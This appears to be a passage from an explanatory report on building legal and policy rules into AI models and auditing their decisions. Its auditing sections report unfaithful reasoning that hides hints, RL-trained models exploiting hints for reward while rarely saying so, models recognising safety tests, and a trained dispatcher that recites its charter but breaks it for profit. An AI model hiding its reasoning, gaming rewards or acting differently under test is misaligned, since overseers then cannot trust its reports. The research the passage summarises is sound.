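The quickest way to apply a rule change is to put it in the prompt without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B after training it on one of their artificial policies, which had five tasks and conditions nested three levels deep. In the override test, the prompt contained the policy's identifier and the parts that had changed. In the substitution test, it contained a complete new policy. The table shows success rates after training on 30,000 trajectories.

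| Policy at the time of use | Untrained model, policy in context | SFT only | Continued pretraining and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Partly changed (override) | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Entirely new (substitution) | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

After SFT alone, the model never succeeded under a partly changed policy (an override), regardless of the amount of training data, and its best score under a new policy (a substitution) was 0.02. With continued pretraining added, success on overrides rose steadily from 0.09 with 1,000 trajectories to 0.25 with 30,000, while success on substitutions peaked at 0.08. The baseline is 0.53 in every row, so Liu and colleagues may have measured it only once, on the original policy.

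The substitution result is the more surprising one, because the prompt contains every rule the model needs, and before training the model could use such a prompt about half the time. The old rules may interfere with the new ones, or the trained model may have learned to work without a policy in the prompt and handled the unfamiliar format badly.

*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, by an overlapping team, offers some evidence for the second explanation. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model that also takes images, on policies in the form of decision trees. In one version of the method, the trained model got 65.85% of cases right without the policy in the prompt. With the same policy back in the prompt, accuracy fell to 35.15%. The rules had not changed, so a conflict between old and new rules can't explain the drop.

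That project also had much better results on overrides. With text-only policies, accuracy under changed conditions was 16.40% after SFT alone and 59.40% after the best method, which added continued pretraining and RL. The model trained with the best method scored 77.80% under the original policy. With policies that included example images, the best method scored about 85% under both the original and changed conditions. The untrained model scored only 13% on the text policies even with the policy in its prompt, so training had not made it worse at following changes.

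The zeros on Qwen3-32B come from single runs on one kind of artificial policy, so they don't show that internalisation always prevents later changes. They are still a good reason to test an override before relying on it. A company that expects to change its policy should also include changed versions in the training data, using examples that state the changes in the prompt and give answers that follow them.

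### Old law and new law in general models

General models have a related problem with real statutes, because they learn law during pretraining and nobody chooses which version they learn. Prior and colleagues tested this with 312 questions on German law. Some depended on amendments made after the models' training data ended, and others on older versions that still applied to the facts. The table shows how often the models' conclusions were fully correct on questions about a single provision. For the last column, a program took the date from each question and searched only the paragraphs in force on that date.

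| Model | Version needed | No text supplied | Web search | Text from the right date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37% | 40% | 50% |

The scores without any text are probably too low because the prompt still required the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of its 115 questions. Even so, searching by date clearly did better than searching the web, which worked worse for older law.

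The date filter is less reliable when a case contains several dates. It would work for the two tenants, but filtering by the date of a home sale could return the wrong definition of a divorce instrument. Someone who knows the transitional rule has to tell the program which date to use.

Models may also apply new law where older law governs, even when they can tell the two apart. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied and in which version. All nine scored above 0.70 when the new Code governed and below 0.25 when an older statute did. Yet in separate quizzes, the same models nearly always distinguished old provisions from new ones and correctly answered more than 80%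 of questions about which law applies when.

A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 0.13 to 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed below 0.16. Stronger models released since then may do better. These results suggest that a prompt should tell the model to determine which version of the law applies before it answers.

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law whose text has since changed. They also gave 13 models the right section of an amended statute, but in its current version rather than the earlier one. This lowered scores by only 0.25 points out of 10 on average, and by 0.45 where the amendment changed the rule itself and not just the wording.

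That average includes some cases where the verdict was reversed. In one case, a woman's sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the text then in force did not list siblings as heirs. A later amendment added them, and a model that received the current text awarded her the money. Checking the section number would not reveal the mistake, because both versions have the same number.

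### Training a model to apply any policy

A developer can also train a model to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, such as a user's message, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary safety classifier, which learns from thousands of labeled examples without receiving the policy behind the labels. If the policy changes, the classifier has to be retrained, while a gpt-oss-safeguard user only has to edit the policy text.

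OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, using RL that rewarded the model for matching experts' judgments on policy labeling tasks. If such training covers many policies, the model has to learn to use the policy text in the prompt, because the right label depends on it. If the training uses one fixed policy, the model can learn the right labels without using the text.

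OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label under all of them.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

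The training raised scores by 11 to 14 percentage points, enough for the small model to match gpt-5-thinking. The scores look low because an answer with even one wrong label counts as wrong. But OpenAI reports no test of whether the model changes only the right decisions when one clause is edited, which is the ability that matters most after an amendment.

OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard, though flexible, can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and can be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute. To save computation, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. A retailer could similarly send only refund requests to the larger model.

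The model's reasoning can help a developer see why a decision went wrong, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A company that has extended its refund limit to 45 days should therefore test the decisions themselves, using returns on days 44 and 46 and purchases from before and after the change.

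## Auditing the model's behaviour against the text

Testing returns on days 44 and 46 shows a retailer whether its model applies the new limit correctly, but an auditor investigating a complaint has to explain one particular decision. Suppose the job mover from section 121 complains about paying tax on $112,500 of a $300,000 gain. The auditor needs traceability, which is the ability to identify the provision, version and facts that produced a decision. The auditor also needs to know whether a different fact or rule would have changed the result.

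### Tracing a program or a proof

Suppose the tax office had used a Catala program that included subsection (c), and had kept the inputs, the log and the version of the code. The log would show that (a) covered the gain, that (b)(3) barred the exclusion because of a sale 18 months earlier, and that (c) allowed three-quarters of the $250,000 cap. OpenFisca's list of variables and parameters could supply much the same trace, with a date and a legal reference for each parameter. To find out what would have changed the result, the auditor edits one thing and runs the program again:

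| Change | Deciding provision | Maximum exclusion | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (c) | $187,500 | $112,500 |
| The earlier sale was 20 months ago | (c) | $208,333 | $91,667 |
| The earlier sale was 25 months ago | (b)(1) | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| The seller has no new job or other reason under (c) | (b)(3) | $0 | $300,000 |
| Congress doubles the caps | (c) | $375,000 | $0 |

Everything else stays the same between runs, so any difference in the result comes from the edit.

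A deontic proof allows the same kind of check. In the case of the clinic that reported a stolen laptop late, the auditor could trace each duty to a labelled rule and rerun the rules with one fact removed.

A trace is useful only if someone can read it. France processed its income tax with 80,000 lines of code in an in-house language and 6,000 lines of C. Merigoux and colleagues write that only the handful of experts who maintained the in-house code could audit it. A trace also contains only what the encoders included. The log of the earlier Catala fragment would not show that (c) is missing, so the auditor has to read the statute as well.

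A fine-tuned model leaves less to work with:

| Question | Program or proof | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Which provision? | The rule that supplied the result | The provision that the model cites |
| Which version? | The version of the code and the date of the facts | The date of the training data, if the developer recorded it |
| On what facts? | The listed inputs | Everything in the prompt, with no record of what mattered |
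| Would a change alter the result? | A second run with one edit | A second run, though new wording alone may alter the answer |

### Stated reasons

The model's own explanation is the easiest evidence to collect. An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in a legal case can look principled while concealing bias or arbitrary patterns.

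When lawyers approve a model's explanation, they show only that it is plausible. For *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset for predicting which Indian statutes apply to a case, legal experts rated how well models' explanations fitted the statutes the models had predicted. DeepSeek averaged 3.83 out of 4, and every model got full marks for most of its explanations. The experts could judge whether an explanation supported the prediction, but not whether the model would have made the same prediction without it.

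Researchers test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

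| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least are also the most likely to come up in ordinary legal advice. For example, a home seller may well write "you told me last week that I could exclude the gain" or "my accountant says I qualify".

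The average across models was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of weights explained little of the variation. These figures depend heavily on the method of measurement. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an average of 82.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 75%, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher score partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. An auditor should therefore not treat any one percentage as a fixed property of a model.

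A rougher keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. Part of the gap could simply come from the prompt, which asked for one of four options and so left little room for background in the answer. In either case, a company that stores only final answers discards the more informative record.

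*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Calculating the reduced cap takes several steps, so reasoning that works out 18/24 × $250,000 probably contributes to the answer. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a sale was "by reason of" a new job doesn't require such working, so a model could reach the verdict before writing any reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

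Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasoning and what actually drives its answer. Young describes an experiment in which RL taught models to exploit hints for reward, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A reward that ignores the cited article, like Compliance Reasoner's, does nothing to prevent this.

### Changing the rule and the facts

An auditor can also change the rule in the question and check whether the verdict changes with it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this with seven open-weight models in *Cited but Not Consulted*. For example, a model received the facts of a European human rights case and had to decide whether they showed a violation of Article 8, on private and family life. It then received the same facts with a question about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The model also had to name the authority it relied on.

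The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed less often:

| Cases | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The article in question | 31% to 59% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law in question | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in question | 43% to 50% |
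| US court decisions | The name of the cited precedent | 0% to 22% |

Two articles can correctly lead to the same verdict on the same facts, so an unchanged verdict is not necessarily an error. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at 12 confidentiality agreements for which the right answers to the two questions differed. A perfect model would have changed its verdict on all 12, but the models did so on only 50% to 67%.

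Even this doesn't show that the models ignored the obligation. Their accuracy on the agreements was between 58% and 77%. If a model is right 70% of the time on each question and its errors are independent, its two verdicts will differ with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

because they differ when both are right or both are wrong. A model that took no account of the obligation would change its verdict only by chance. The results therefore look more like frequent mistakes than like a complete disregard for the rule, although 12 agreements are too few to be sure.

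The low figures for precedents are also less alarming than they seem. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text unchanged, and they acknowledge that the name may have been redundant. A lawyer could often pick the same holding from the surrounding text.

Their control test may be the most useful result for an auditor. Rewording the question, while keeping its meaning, the facts and the article the same, changed between 14% and 23% of verdicts in the five models they tested. If an auditor removes the new job from the job mover's case and gets a different answer, the cause could be the missing job or just the new wording. The auditor therefore first has to reword the original case several times and confirm that the answer doesn't change.

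The model's explanation can suggest which facts to change. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factors that a model's reasoning identified as decisive and check whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies. If a model writes that the job was decisive, removing the job should eliminate the exclusion, while changing the colour of the house should have no effect. A model that passes has accurately described its behaviour on those inputs, which is most of what a person contesting the decision needs. *Position* also proposes using such tests in training, so that stated reasons predict behaviour better.

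### Reciting a policy and following it

An auditor might also ask the model what the policy says. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of question on the same artificial policy they used for the tests of changed rules. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the table gives those scores. With the policy in its prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 0.76 on these questions and completed 53% of tasks.

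| Training trajectories | Recall, SFT only | Recall, continued pretraining and SFT | Tasks completed, continued pretraining and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 39% |
| 20,000 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 41% |
| 30,000 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 47% |

The model got worse at stating the policy as it got better at applying it. Liu and colleagues suggest that SFT tends to hard-code solutions to tasks instead of teaching the rules. The scores of exactly zero could also mean that the model treated every question about the policy as a task to carry out. It could still respond normally, since it followed general instructions about as well as before, but the policy's identifier in the prompt may have triggered this habit. These are single runs, but the decline across five amounts of data is too regular to dismiss.

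The opposite failure also happens. The shipping dispatcher that Baines and colleagues trained could recite its charter but still broke it in most cases where the charter conflicted with profit. How well a model recites its charter is therefore no evidence of whether it complies, so the auditor has to test recitation and compliance separately.

The separation also affects customers who ask for a reason. The model trained on 30,000 trajectories might refuse a refund correctly and then misstate the rule behind the refusal. The company could make the quotation accurate by attaching the policy text when it asks for the explanation. But the model made the decision in a run without that text, so the explanation would describe a rule that fits the decision, and only further tests could show whether the model had applied it.

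### Looking for the training examples

If the decision came from training, the auditor could try to find the examples responsible. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this for thousands of examples costs too much, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. For a training example z among n examples, and a question and answer q, the estimate is

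change in loss on q from removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Each gradient ∇L measures how small changes in the weights affect the loss for that example. The matrix H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A positive result means that removing z would make the answer less likely, so z supported it.

For a model with eight billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it heavily. The scores can also understate the effect of duplicates. If forty examples teach a model that recent sellers get no exclusion, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though together they determine the answer. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights in 2023 and found that typical outputs did not come from a handful of training sequences. For answers learned through RL, the developer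 would also need to have kept the model's outputs from training and their rewards.

Removing groups of examples is more practical. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Compliance Reasoner on only about 1,350 cases and wrote each from a known path through the law. An auditor could drop every case written from Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, repeat the fine-tuning and compare the verdicts on facial recognition. A change would link the behaviour to that provision, but the absence of one would be harder to interpret, since the model may have learned about the ban from news and commentary in its original training data.

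### What a clean test run supports

An auditor who can't trace decisions can still estimate how often they are wrong. Suppose a model gets all of 300 independent test cases right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests. With one failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

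The bound holds only for cases drawn the same way as the test cases, and a random sample of 300 sellers would probably include nobody like the job mover. The two-year tests, the bar in (b)(3) and the reasons in (c) combine in eight ways. To get the 1% bound for each combination, the auditor needs 300 cases of each, or 2,400 in all.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Thirty cases in ten wordings each are not 300 independent tests, because a model that gets one wording of a case wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too. If a developer fixes the model after each failure and reruns the same cases, it will eventually get a perfect score, but that score is little evidence of how it would do on new cases. The expected answers have to be right as well, and there may be no settled answer for a term like "unforeseen circumstances".

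Some models can recognise safety tests, as Kolt and colleagues note, so a failure rate measured in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Checking a random sample of real decisions avoids this problem, although someone has to establish the facts of each one. An audit result also applies only to the weights, prompt and settings tested. The model that Simpson and colleagues tested in March made far fewer errors in April under the same name, and the name would not reveal a change for the worse either.

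Programs benefit from the same tests, but the auditor can also read their code to see which branches the tests have missed.

### Models as assessors

Auditors may want models to do some of this work because assessing one AI system's compliance can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark measures how closely models' assessments under the EU AI Act match those of people with legal training.

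Real technical documentation is mostly confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Six lawyers, law graduates and law students then rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt.

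The ratings didn't always match the verdicts intended at generation. Only a third of the excerpts were supposed to be compliant, but 43% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and another 18% were 3. Using the intended verdicts as labels, as Hu and colleagues did for Compliance Reasoner, would have produced many labels that legally trained readers doubted.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one consistently harsh and one lenient, and excluding them would have raised alpha to about 0.79. The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit scoring system, which got ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

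Ten models rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model with the median of the three human ratings. Kappa also measures agreement, and 1 again means perfect agreement. The third column gives the model's average rating minus the experts'.

| Model | Kappa | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
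| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. This doesn't show that it is more reliable than the experts, because the median of three ratings is steadier than any single rating and easier to agree with.

The direction of the errors matters more than their size. o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did, and only 2% as less compliant, so a company that relied on it would miss violations much more often than it raised false alarms. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall. Newer models may do better than these ten, but an auditor should still measure a model's bias before using it as an assessor.

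The models also had an easier task than a real assessor, because they read a short excerpt about a single article, with the article supplied, and nobody had an incentive to mislead them. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write documentation to suit the model that will assess it. Documentation describes how a system should work, so even a perfect assessment of it would not test the system's actual decisions. If one model makes the decisions and a similar one checks them, they may share a misreading of the law, as judge models sometimes do.

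### Readable code and unlawful decisions

A decision can be traceable and still be illegal. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. But the law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

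Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. Their income over the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt, although the person owed nothing. The agency asked people to disprove the figures with payslips that were often years old, and used the average if they couldn't.

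An auditor could have answered nearly every question about such a debt except which provision authorised it. The calculation was a single division, its inputs were on file, and anyone could rerun it with a different income. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, in its 2023 report, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. Writing each line of code beside the statute, as in Catala, would have made the mismatch obvious to a reader, but officials went ahead despite already having that advice. The commission recommended that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and that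 government make the business rules and algorithms available for independent scrutiny.

Traceability still helped after a court rejected averaging, because the government could identify the debts that depended on it and repay them. If a fine-tuned model had learned the same shortcut from past decisions, investigators would first have had to prove that it was averaging, then work out which decisions averaging had changed. But public code only helps if someone checks it. The error in the French benefits simulator stayed in open-source code until the Catala team happened to compare results.

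### What the law asks for

Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) points out in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. European law gives them several rights to an explanation.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

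The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. An explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough, but a complex formula would not. The table of changes to the job mover's case contains that kind of information. Because the court required an explanation of the principles actually applied, a model's account of its own reasoning might not qualify, however convincing it is, and tests that change one fact at a time come closer to meeting the requirement.

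The EU may revise these rights. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR and other laws was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people who rely on an AI system's output. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, but not a shop's refund assistant. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

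The starting date for the right in Article 86 is not entirely clear. Under the amended Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, including Article 86. But the section that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk applies only from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then none of its systems is legally high-risk, so nobody can use the right.

French law is more specific about public bodies. An administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must tell the person affected. On request, it must also explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data it used and their sources, the parameters and weightings it applied to the person's case, and the operations it carried out. A Catala log could provide most of this information. A literal list of a language model's parameters would contain billions of numbers and would not explain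 the decision.

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that officials must be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in the person's case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation can't be the sole basis for such a decision. A fine-tuned model whose weights stay fixed after testing doesn't revise its own rules, so the ban may not cover it. The duty to explain is harder to meet, because the administration would have to know what the model had learned from the policy.
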